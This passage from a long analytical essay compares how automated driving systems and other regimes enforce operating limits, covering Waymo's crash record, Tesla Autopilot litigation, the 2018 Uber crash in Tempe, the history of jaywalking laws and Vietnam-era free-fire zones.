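| anyone suffered a reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
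| a pedestrian suffered an injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| a cyclist suffered an injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The expected figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road. Waymo's researchers weight them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also adjust the human injury figures upward, because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than expected.

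The percentage reductions vary between cities mainly because human drivers' crash rates vary. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles, although its own rates in the two cities are fairly close.

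Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but its researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, and anyone can download the data behind the current one. The independent IIHS study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

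IIHS found that results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data. The San Francisco figure is consistent with Waymo's much larger reduction in injuries because it includes minor collisions. It suggests that the advantage is smaller for minor crashes in a crowded city.

Waymo's injury figures are slightly lower because some of its cars drive with nobody inside to injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its report on the study. Empty cars cannot explain the whole gap, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag crashes are down too, by 82%. Empty cars also don't explain the drop in pedestrian injuries.

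Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers in the IIHS data, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that Waymo avoids hitting others by braking so cautiously that they hit it instead, which would transfer the risk to them.

These numbers exclude freeways, and none of the five areas has much snow. They do not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so beating their average is easier than beating a sober driver in a new car. Waymo partly answers this point by citing insurance research, which found that over 25 million miles its cars produced 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. Deaths remain too rare to compare. At the American average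 of a little over one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three in the distance Waymo has covered.

Restricting the cars to mapped streets cannot explain most of the gain, because the human drivers in the comparison used the same kinds of street in the same areas. Some of the gain comes from the cars never being drunk or distracted, and much of the rest must come from recognising people and other vehicles and responding well. Waymo keeps its cars to places it has mapped and conditions it has tested, but the cars also use cameras, radar and laser scanners to detect pedestrians at all times. This matches the case in the earlier arithmetic that combined a zone with recognition, except that here the streets are still full of people.

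Waymo's record also weakens Robbins's case against automated cars. Its cars have reduced injuries to pedestrians without keeping any of them off the streets, although the cars still fail his test for an acceptable machine. This suggests that the test is too strict for cars, at least if the alternative is a human driver.

### School buses, floods and dead traffic lights

In 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. American drivers must stop for such a bus because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November the school district in Austin had counted 19 similar cases since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December, which for a fault like this means a software update.

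The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school until it had fixed the fault. Waymo declined and kept working on the software. The restriction would almost certainly have worked at once, but it would have stopped service during some of the company's busiest periods. Because Waymo chose to improve recognition instead, the service kept running and children bore whatever risk remained while the engineers tried again.

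This fault appears in crash statistics only if a car hits a child, so a company could have an excellent injury record even if its cars passed stopped school buses every week.

Waymo's cars have also driven onto flooded roads. A flooded street can be outside the permitted conditions even though it is in the permitted area, and the map will not show this. SAE lists flooded roads among the conditions that even a Level 5 car might have to wait out, so the car should stop before the water. A car that drives in has failed to recognise the boundary, and defining the boundary more carefully on paper would not help.

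In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation of what they detect from remote staff, who answer the requests but do not drive the cars. With so many signals out, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited. Waymo suspended the service.

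Each car stopped as a precaution. One car waiting at a junction is only a nuisance, but dozens can block a road that ambulances and fire engines need during an emergency. A fallback that is safe for a single vehicle may not be safe for a fleet when the same event affects every car in it. Other road users bear the consequences, which will not appear in the crash comparison either unless somebody collides with a stopped car. California can partly remedy this by ordering a fleet out of an area, provided the cars can still move.

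### Tesla's limits in the manual

Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and nothing crosses in front. It told drivers not to use Autosteer on city streets or where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. But the car let drivers switch Autosteer on almost anywhere the cameras could find lane markings.

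In May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, on a highway with side roads joining it, when a truck turned across the road. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and Brown died in the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by allowing long periods of inattention and use on roads that Tesla had advised against.

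In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict their automated control systems to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB can only make recommendations, since NHTSA has the power to order recalls.

A very similar crash killed Jeremy Banner in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Banner switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Model 3 went under a truck crossing the highway. The car detected no hands on the wheel for nearly eight seconds before the impact, while it travelled about 240 metres at 69 mph. This time the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system to suitable conditions as a contributing cause. It also criticised NHTSA for having no way to check whether carmakers had adequate safeguards.

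Tesla replied that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using the system is acceptable. In 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla was the only one of the six companies that had not formally responded to the recommendations.

J3016 partly supports Tesla's position. Under J3016, the driver decides when to engage a Level 2 system, and only Level 3 and 4 systems are expected to enforce their limits. But SAE states that Levels 1 to 4 all have limited ODDs, so Autopilot had limits whether or not the car enforced them. J3016 also doesn't settle who should enforce them. SAE describes its levels as technical and descriptive, and says they impose no requirements.

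Cars could also enforce such limits. Since 2017, General Motors had sold Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that worked only on highways the company had mapped and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla's cars could tell some types of road apart, and since early 2016 they had limited Autosteer's speed on residential streets and on roads without a central divider. Tesla could have used the same information to stop Autosteer from engaging on those roads at all, although map errors would then have caused more false refusals.

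A system that works on more roads is worth more to buyers. If the driver bears the blame when it fails on an unsuitable road, the maker has less reason to rule those roads out. This is moral hazard in Krugman's sense, and it would exist even if everyone at Tesla believed that attentive drivers could use Autopilot safely anywhere.

Attention is hard to sustain. IIHS warns that monotonous supervision tires drivers and that many trust partial automation too much. The low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear, probably adds to the problem, because as Autopilot improved on ordinary stretches of road, drivers had fewer reasons to keep watching for situations it could not handle.

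### The 2023 recall and the Benavides verdict

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles in the United States, nearly every car it had sold there. NHTSA had concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with the analysis but sent out a software update. The update made the warnings more prominent and checked drivers more closely when they used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. It also suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, but it did not confine Autosteer to the roads named in the manual.

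NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have played a part. The same day it began to examine whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update were still crashing. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which meant that part still depended on the driver.

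The case that went furthest in court arose from a crash before the recall. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

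Their lawyers argued, among other things, that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla maintained that McGee alone was at fault. He had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and had taken his eyes off the road. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to the Benavides estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement.

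Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending that summer.

Several organisations have backed Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of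 the compensation. The Chamber's brief opposes any legal duty to adopt non-standard safety features. If a lock that keeps driver assistance off unsuitable roads counts as such a feature, the ruling could affect whether a carmaker may state a limit only in the manual when it knows how to make the car enforce it.

The argument about punishment is separate from the argument about fault. A driver can be two-thirds responsible for a crash that a different design would have prevented, and the jury's split reflects that possibility. It is harder to determine whether an enforced limit would have saved Benavides. If Autosteer had been unable to engage on that road, McGee might have waited to pick up his phone, or he might have reached for it anyway and hit the same SUV. The plaintiffs' case depends on it being likely enough that he would have waited. Evidence that drivers supervise automation badly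 makes that plausible, but it cannot establish what McGee would have done.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a pattern behind such cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over an automated system, usually the nearest human operator, takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the organisation behind it.

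Two of Elish's cases involve a nuclear plant and an airliner. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a control-room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and the operators assumed the valve had closed when it was in fact stuck open. In 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Many accounts of both accidents focused on human error and paid less attention to the designs that had left people with poor information or too little practice. Elish also discusses the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, after which prosecutors charged the test car's safety driver but not the company.

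Elish's idea fits some Autopilot crashes better than others. Banner had the legal duty to watch the road, but Tesla had given him a system that allowed him to stop watching on a highway it could not handle. McGee had much more control. He was pressing the accelerator and chose to look for his phone, so he deserved most of the blame he received. Elish's argument is about misplaced responsibility and does not excuse every careless driver. It does explain why a limit in the manual appeals to the maker, who can point to it after a crash and present the driver as the only person who broke a rule.

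Waymo cannot easily blame the driver, because there is no driver. J3016 treats everyone in a Level 4 car as a passenger, with no duty to watch the road. When the car passes a stopped school bus, regulators and parents go directly to the company. That gives Waymo a stronger reason to keep improving both its cars' operating limits and their recognition, although it can still try to blame another driver or a pedestrian.

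The two kinds of limit differ most when somebody ignores them. Waymo does not give a ride to a passenger who asks to go outside its service area. A Tesla driver could turn on Autosteer in a city street despite the limit in the manual, which then mattered only if there was a crash and a lawyer cited it. Telling drivers where a system is unreliable may persuade some of them not to use it there. When others use it anyway, the car encounters as many people as before and is just as likely to misjudge them, so the warning changes only who is blamed.

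Enforcing a limit would not have made Autopilot better at recognising a truck, and Waymo's problems with floods show that software can miss a boundary too. But an enforced limit fails only when the car misjudges the conditions, whereas a limit in a manual can fail whenever a driver forgets it, misunderstands it or decides to take a chance. When that happens, the person harmed may be a roadside bystander who has never seen the manual.

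## Clearing pedestrians from the street: jaywalking and the Tempe crash

An operational design domain limits where a car may drive itself, whereas jaywalking laws limit pedestrians by forbidding them to cross a street outside a crosswalk or against a signal. American cities adopted these laws for cars with human drivers, mostly in the 1920s. Almost a century later, Uber tested an automated car whose software did not account for jaywalkers, and the car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across the road.

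### How American cities cleared the roadway

In 1910 most people in American cities regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Pedestrians crossed where they liked, and children played in the road. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Street Rivals* (2007) how cars upset this arrangement. People bought cars because cars were faster than horses, but most city dwellers thought people should not drive fast in the streets. Traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

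Cities first tried to restrict the cars. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 mph, which police could hardly enforce. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring governors, devices that would shut off a car's engine at 25 mph. A governor is a limit that the car enforces, like the safeguards the NTSB later wanted for Autopilot. The local motor trade paid for a large campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

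The vote still alarmed the industry, which then worked harder to change what people thought streets were for. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had argued in 1920 that the public must learn that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon".

Laws alone had achieved little. KCUR (2026) dates the first ordinance against jaywalking to Kansas City in 1911, with fines of $5 to $50. Norton, interviewed by Hill (2025) in *Walk, don't walk, actually just don't walk*, puts it in 1912 and says that Kansas City enforced its rule but Boston and Minneapolis barely did. Even in Kansas City, some women hit policemen with their parasols when told to leave the roadway, and the police relaxed enforcement. Judges elsewhere often sided with pedestrians.

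Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too unsophisticated to walk properly in a city. During public safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining that they had been jaywalking, and San Francisco pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courts. In a New York parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

Los Angeles used both ridicule and law against jaywalkers. Its traffic ordinance took effect in January 1925, after the local automobile club had persuaded the city to delay enforcement and had arranged nightly radio talks about the new rules. At first the police mostly blew whistles at jaywalkers, who retreated to the kerb in front of an amused crowd, but later they made arrests. Other cities copied the ordinance, and by 1930 most Americans accepted that a pedestrian who obstructed traffic was in the wrong.

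The industry also tried to change who got the blame for accidents. In 1924 a carmakers' association, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, offered newspapers blank accident forms. It would collect the completed forms and turn them into statistics for the newspapers to print. Before any forms came back, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, said that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. That November a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, complained that it had become fashionable to attribute 70% to 90% of accidents to jaywalking.

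Older histories give more weight to what the public wanted. John Rae wrote in 1984 of an American "love affair" with the car, and Scott Bottles concluded in 1987 that the people of Los Angeles had chosen it over public transport. Norton disputes this view, but some of his evidence supports it. Seven to one is a wide margin to attribute to advertising alone, and the automobile club's E. B. Lefferts said pedestrian control was not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. By then, fear had also driven many pedestrians off the roadway.

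Norton's case is stronger on the narrower claim that organised groups shaped the rules and who was blamed. A review of his later book in the journal *Isis*, reproduced by Automobile and American Life (2009), found this part convincing. It is harder to tell whether the new rules saved lives, because American road deaths kept rising until the late 1930s while deaths per mile driven fell.

### Mill Avenue, 18 March 2018

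Just before ten at night, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car was within its operational design domain, because the system would engage only on routes Uber had mapped, and Uber allowed tests at night and at speeds up to 45 mph.

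The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The car had time to stop, but its software did not predict that she would enter its lane.

The software classed each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal and a tracking history, which was the series of positions where the sensors had already detected the object. The software assigned the goal according to the class. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated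 the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
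| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

A few seconds of Herzberg's positions would have shown that she was moving across the road, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it had only a fraction of a second of new history, and it based its prediction on the goal it assigned to a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane, which was to continue in that lane and pass safely beside the car.

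At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the collision was unavoidable. In such cases, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually instead of braking as hard as permitted. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

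### From a false assumption to a failure of recognition

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the report's fuller explanation, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, although one passage can be read as saying it could not. It could also predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their movement. But it did not assign them the goal of crossing, as it did for pedestrians at a crosswalk, so it needed uninterrupted tracking to predict a crossing that a human driver would suspect at once.

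Uber designed its software on the assumption that people follow the rule to use crosswalks. This assumption mattered most when the sensor data were ambiguous. Someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road is difficult to classify, and when the class is uncertain, a prediction has to rely more on what usually happens in that place. Uber had left crossing on foot out of the possibilities there.

Uber had good reason to know that the premise was false. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on about 500 feet of the avenue, though a nearby musical event had probably raised the number. The median also had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk, despite signs directing people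 to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north.

A false assumption is less dangerous if a backup can catch the mistake. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With that system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors would work perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, ran a physical test with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

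The operator was the last safeguard. Phone records show that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip, and the operator was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars, and it rarely checked the video of its operators. This operator had completed the same route 73 times without such an emergency, which is likely to make it hard for anyone to keep watching for one.

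After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it and to consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation, the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The city replaced the brick path with rocks and added signs. Either Uber's changes or the city's might have saved Herzberg, but only Uber's would protect someone crossing elsewhere.

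### Who was charged

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgment. She was breaking Arizona law by crossing there, but another state law required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians on any road.

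In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for the crash. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors charged none of the engineers or managers who had chosen the braking delay, the smaller crew or the assumption about crosswalks. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

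Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because watching television was a serious failure for someone whose job was to watch the road. But Vasquez was the only person to face punishment for a crash that several of Uber's decisions had made more likely.

### Ng, Brooks and the well-behaved pedestrian

A few months after Herzberg's death, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving start-up Drive.AI, argued that people could help automated cars by behaving predictably. "What we tell people is, 'Please be lawful and please be considerate,'" he said (Los Angeles Times, 2018). He told The Verge that a car could probably handle someone on a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but that bouncing along the middle of a highway would be dangerous however good the software was.

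The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, replied that this abandoned developers' original promise that automated cars would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths. Now the cars would do so only if everybody else changed their behaviour. If governments could change behaviour that easily, Brooks wrote, they could ask people to stop driving drunk and save thousands of lives immediately. He also feared that pedestrians would get the blame for their own deaths. Streetsblog USA's *If Self-Driving Cars Can't Detect Jaywalkers, They Shouldn't Be on the Roads* (2018) likewise accused the industry of shifting blame to pedestrians.

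Ng is right that no driver, human or automated, can avoid everyone who jumps into the road. All traffic depends on people being somewhat predictable. His two historical examples support his argument less well. People have learned to stay off railway lines, as he said, but a railway occupies a narrow strip of land that most people have no need to walk on. In his other example, drivers have learned that a child may run out near a school bus. There the drivers adapt to the pedestrians, which is what Ng's critics wanted from automated cars.

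Another supporter of public education, Maya Pindeus, pointed to awareness campaigns that Germany and Austria began in the 1960s. German pedestrian deaths fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. The campaigns may have helped, but Germany also lowered speed limits over those decades, and vehicles and emergency care improved, so the figures cannot show how much the campaigns contributed.

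The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate how often a car meets pedestrians in the road from how often it makes errors in handling them. Asking people to use crosswalks may reduce the number of encounters, but it becomes dangerous when designers respond by making the car worse at handling people who cross elsewhere, as Uber did. In 2018, both Uber and Waymo said they aimed to build a car that could cope with the world as it is. Waymo's later safety record suggests that this was achievable without retraining the public, and it counts against Brooks's expectation that cities would have to change first.

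### New lanes and repealed laws

Most proposals for changing roads have been milder than Robbins's road reserved for automated cars. In an essay for *Wired*, written before the pogo-stick interview, Ng and a colleague suggested "only modest changes", as quoted in Highways Magazine. For example, construction workers could direct automated cars with wireless beacons instead of hand signals. Brad Ideas' *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* notes that the press made the essay sound more radical than it was. A beacon makes the worker easier to recognise and excludes nobody from the road, but a car that relied on beacons might endanger a worker who had forgotten one.

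Dedicated lanes restrict the operating environment further. In 2020 Michigan announced a project with the infrastructure company Cavnue to develop lanes suited to automated vehicles between Detroit and Ann Arbor. Reserving a freeway lane takes no space from pedestrians, who are already legally barred from freeways. On a city street, the same lane would need barriers or frequent crossings, and would take space from people who use the street now.

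Meanwhile, some American cities and states have relaxed their jaywalking laws. Kansas City repealed its offence in 2021, about 110 years after creating it. Since 2023, police in California have been allowed to stop someone for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. In 2024, New York City passed a law that lets pedestrians cross outside crosswalks and against the signal, though they must still give way to traffic when they do. Supporters of these changes argued mainly that police enforced the old laws disproportionately against Black and Latino people. If a carmaker designed its software on the assumption that nobody crosses mid-block, the software would now fail to account for something that people in New York have a legal right to do.

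### When separation works

The best argument for redesigning roads is that physical separation has saved many lives. Britain's motorways, which exclude pedestrians and cyclists, carry about a fifth of the country's traffic but account for only around 6% of its road deaths. Japan's first bullet-train line opened in 1964 without level crossings, and in its first 60 years no passenger died in a collision or derailment. Brooks makes a similar point about driverless trains at airports, where glass walls and platform doors keep passengers off the track. Separation lets these vehicles travel at speeds that would be too dangerous on a shared street.

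The motorway figures overstate what keeping pedestrians out achieves by itself, because motorways also separate opposing traffic and have no ordinary junctions. Some of the danger to pedestrians also remains on the roads where they still walk. But keeping them off motorways surely has a large effect, since a car at 70 mph would kill most of the people it hit.

Governments built most motorways and bullet train lines on new routes rather than existing streets, with bridges and tunnels for people who needed to cross, so few pedestrians lost a street they had been using. On a smaller scale, Los Angeles voters approved a bond in the 1920s to pay for pedestrian tunnels under busy roads near schools. According to Norton, the automobile club backed the tunnels partly because they let traffic move faster, but they also gave children a safe way across.

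A barrier serves pedestrians less well if it comes without a new crossing. From where Herzberg crossed Mill Avenue, the crosswalk to the north is less than two minutes' walk away. The next one to the south is 2,700 feet away, about ten minutes on foot, and anyone going to a point directly across the road would then have to walk back.

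## Free-fire zones in Vietnam and Kherson

Pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in Los Angeles in 1925 risked arrest and some ridicule, but drivers still had to try not to hit them. In a free-fire zone, soldiers could shoot at anyone who had not left. American and South Vietnamese forces created many of these zones during the Vietnam War, largely because they could not tell guerrillas from farmers. Simons, who covered the war for the Associated Press, recalls in *Free Fire Zones* that the guerrillas commonly wore the same black cotton clothes as most peasants. American troops seldom knew for certain which side a village was on.

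Since 2024, Russian Telegram channels have used similar language about Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the front line. They mark inhabited districts as a "red zone" where anything that moves is a target. The weapons there are mostly small drones, whose pilots watch the target on live video.

### How American forces made a zone

The Department of the Army (1970) reprinted many of the American command's directives in Vietnam as exhibits to its inquiry into My Lai, where American soldiers killed several hundred villagers in March 1968. A directive from January of that year covered artillery, mortars and naval guns, and required the South Vietnamese government or armed forces to approve each free-fire zone. Gunners could then use unobserved fire, in which nobody watches where the shells land, against any target inside the zone. The rules outside these zones were stricter.

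| Target | Must somebody observe the fire? | Must a Vietnamese official approve the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything inside an approved zone | No | No |
| Uninhabited area outside a zone, target clearly hostile | Yes | No |
| Uninhabited area outside a zone, unobserved fire at troops not in contact | No | Yes |
| Village or hamlet with civilians in it | Yes | Yes, and usually after a warning to the inhabitants |

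Approving a zone therefore replaced many separate approvals. Gunners no longer had to ask a province or district chief, who might have known that people had gone back to a valley that week to cut rice.

The army was supposed to get people out before the firing began. Under a directive of October 1966, commanders were to warn civilians of air strikes and operations by leaflet and broadcast whenever possible, as long as this did not endanger the mission. Sometimes troops moved the inhabitants. In January 1967, during Operation Cedar Falls, they removed about 6,000 people from Ben Suc and neighbouring villages north of Saigon, flattened the houses and opened the area to unrestricted fire.

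By then, the command had already replaced "free fire zone", a term from 1965, with "specified strike zone", according to Porter's *My Lai Probe Hid Policy That Led to Massacre*. The October 1966 directive uses the new term. Simons dates the old term's disappearance later, to the end of the decade, perhaps because soldiers kept using it.

The new name came with a rule that commanders draw strike zones to exclude populated areas, "except those in accepted VC bases". (VC stands for Viet Cong, the American name for the communist guerrillas in the South.) The Army's inquiry into My Lai cited the exclusion of populated areas as one of the directive's significant points, according to The Nation's *The Untold Story of My Lai*. Under the exception, a village could lie inside a strike zone if the authorities accepted that it belonged to a guerrilla base. The 1968 directive doesn't make clear whether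 the protections for villages still applied there.

Even a commander who wanted to keep every village out of a strike zone needed to know where the villages were. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, describes an American system set up in 1967 to rate the security of every hamlet in South Vietnam. Officials might not recognise a community as a hamlet if the guerrillas controlled it completely and the government had no administration there. In the months after the first report, the Americans found hundreds of hamlets missing from the government's lists. The places most likely to end up in a strike zone were also the most likely to be missing from the records.

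### The written rule and the practice

Under the written rules, entering a free-fire zone did not make anyone an enemy. Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone*, a short definition of the term, says that forces assumed anyone left in a cleared zone was hostile, but that the commander still had to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The directives also explain why the assumption was unsafe. The October 1966 directive says that farmers largely could not control whether they lived under the government or the guerrillas. Another, from April 1967, warns troops that people who had lived under the Viet Cong "are not necessarily hostile", and that treating them all as the enemy would defeat the purpose of the war.

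The command had careful procedures for doubtful cases when the person was in custody. A directive of March 1968 required a tribunal of at least three officers, including a military lawyer, to hear the case of any detainee whose right to prisoner-of-war status was in doubt. The detainee could call witnesses and have counsel, who got a week to prepare. A tied vote went in the detainee's favour. By contrast, a helicopter crew might look at someone in a strike zone for a few seconds, and no one observed the people under unobserved artillery fire.

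Simons writes that commanders carried wallet-sized cards telling them to use their firepower with care, and that the Pentagon kept adding rules to the cards. Many cards stayed in a trouser pocket for the whole tour of duty. Simons also cites Major Mark Martens, a US Army lawyer, who called these rules "radically ineffective".

General Bernard Rogers, who helped command the division that cleared Ben Suc, later wrote the Army's history of the operation. Two days after it ended, he flew over the area by helicopter and saw many people on bicycles and on foot who, he wrote, appeared to be Viet Cong. Some probably were, because the guerrillas did come back. But guerrillas and civilians look much the same from the air, and several thousand farmers had just lost their homes nearby. Rogers almost certainly assumed that the civilians had gone for good.

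The presumption that anyone present was an enemy could rest on a timetable as well as a boundary. Before My Lai, officers told the soldiers that the civilians would have left for market by seven in the morning, so anyone still in the village would be a guerrilla or a sympathiser. The soldiers found women, children and old men, most of them at home, and killed them at close range. Better eyesight would not have prevented the killings, because the soldiers could already see whom they were shooting.

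Commanders also had a reason not to check who had been killed. The United States measured progress largely by the "body count", the number of enemy dead that units reported. *The War in Numbers* reports that a low count hurt an officer's chances of promotion, and that officers commonly inflated their figures by inventing deaths or including civilians caught in the crossfire. This was worse than ordinary moral hazard, because an officer could get credit for mistakenly killing a civilian if nobody identified the victim.

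The October 1966 directive required the commander to arrange prompt compensation with the province chief after an operation that killed civilians or damaged their property. But for deaths to be compensated, someone had to know about them and record them as civilian. Unobserved fire made it unlikely that anyone would know, and the presumption of hostility made it less likely that the dead would be recorded as civilians.

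### Why people stayed or came back

Simons reports that illiterate peasants could not read the warning leaflets and that hurried evacuations left large numbers of civilians behind. Other villagers understood the warning but had strong reasons to stay. Their rice, animals and ancestral graves were in the village, and the alternative was often a crowded camp with little work. Guerrillas sometimes stopped people from leaving because they depended on villagers for food and labour. Those who did leave might return for a day to harvest a field, which put them in the zone long after the army had recorded it as empty.

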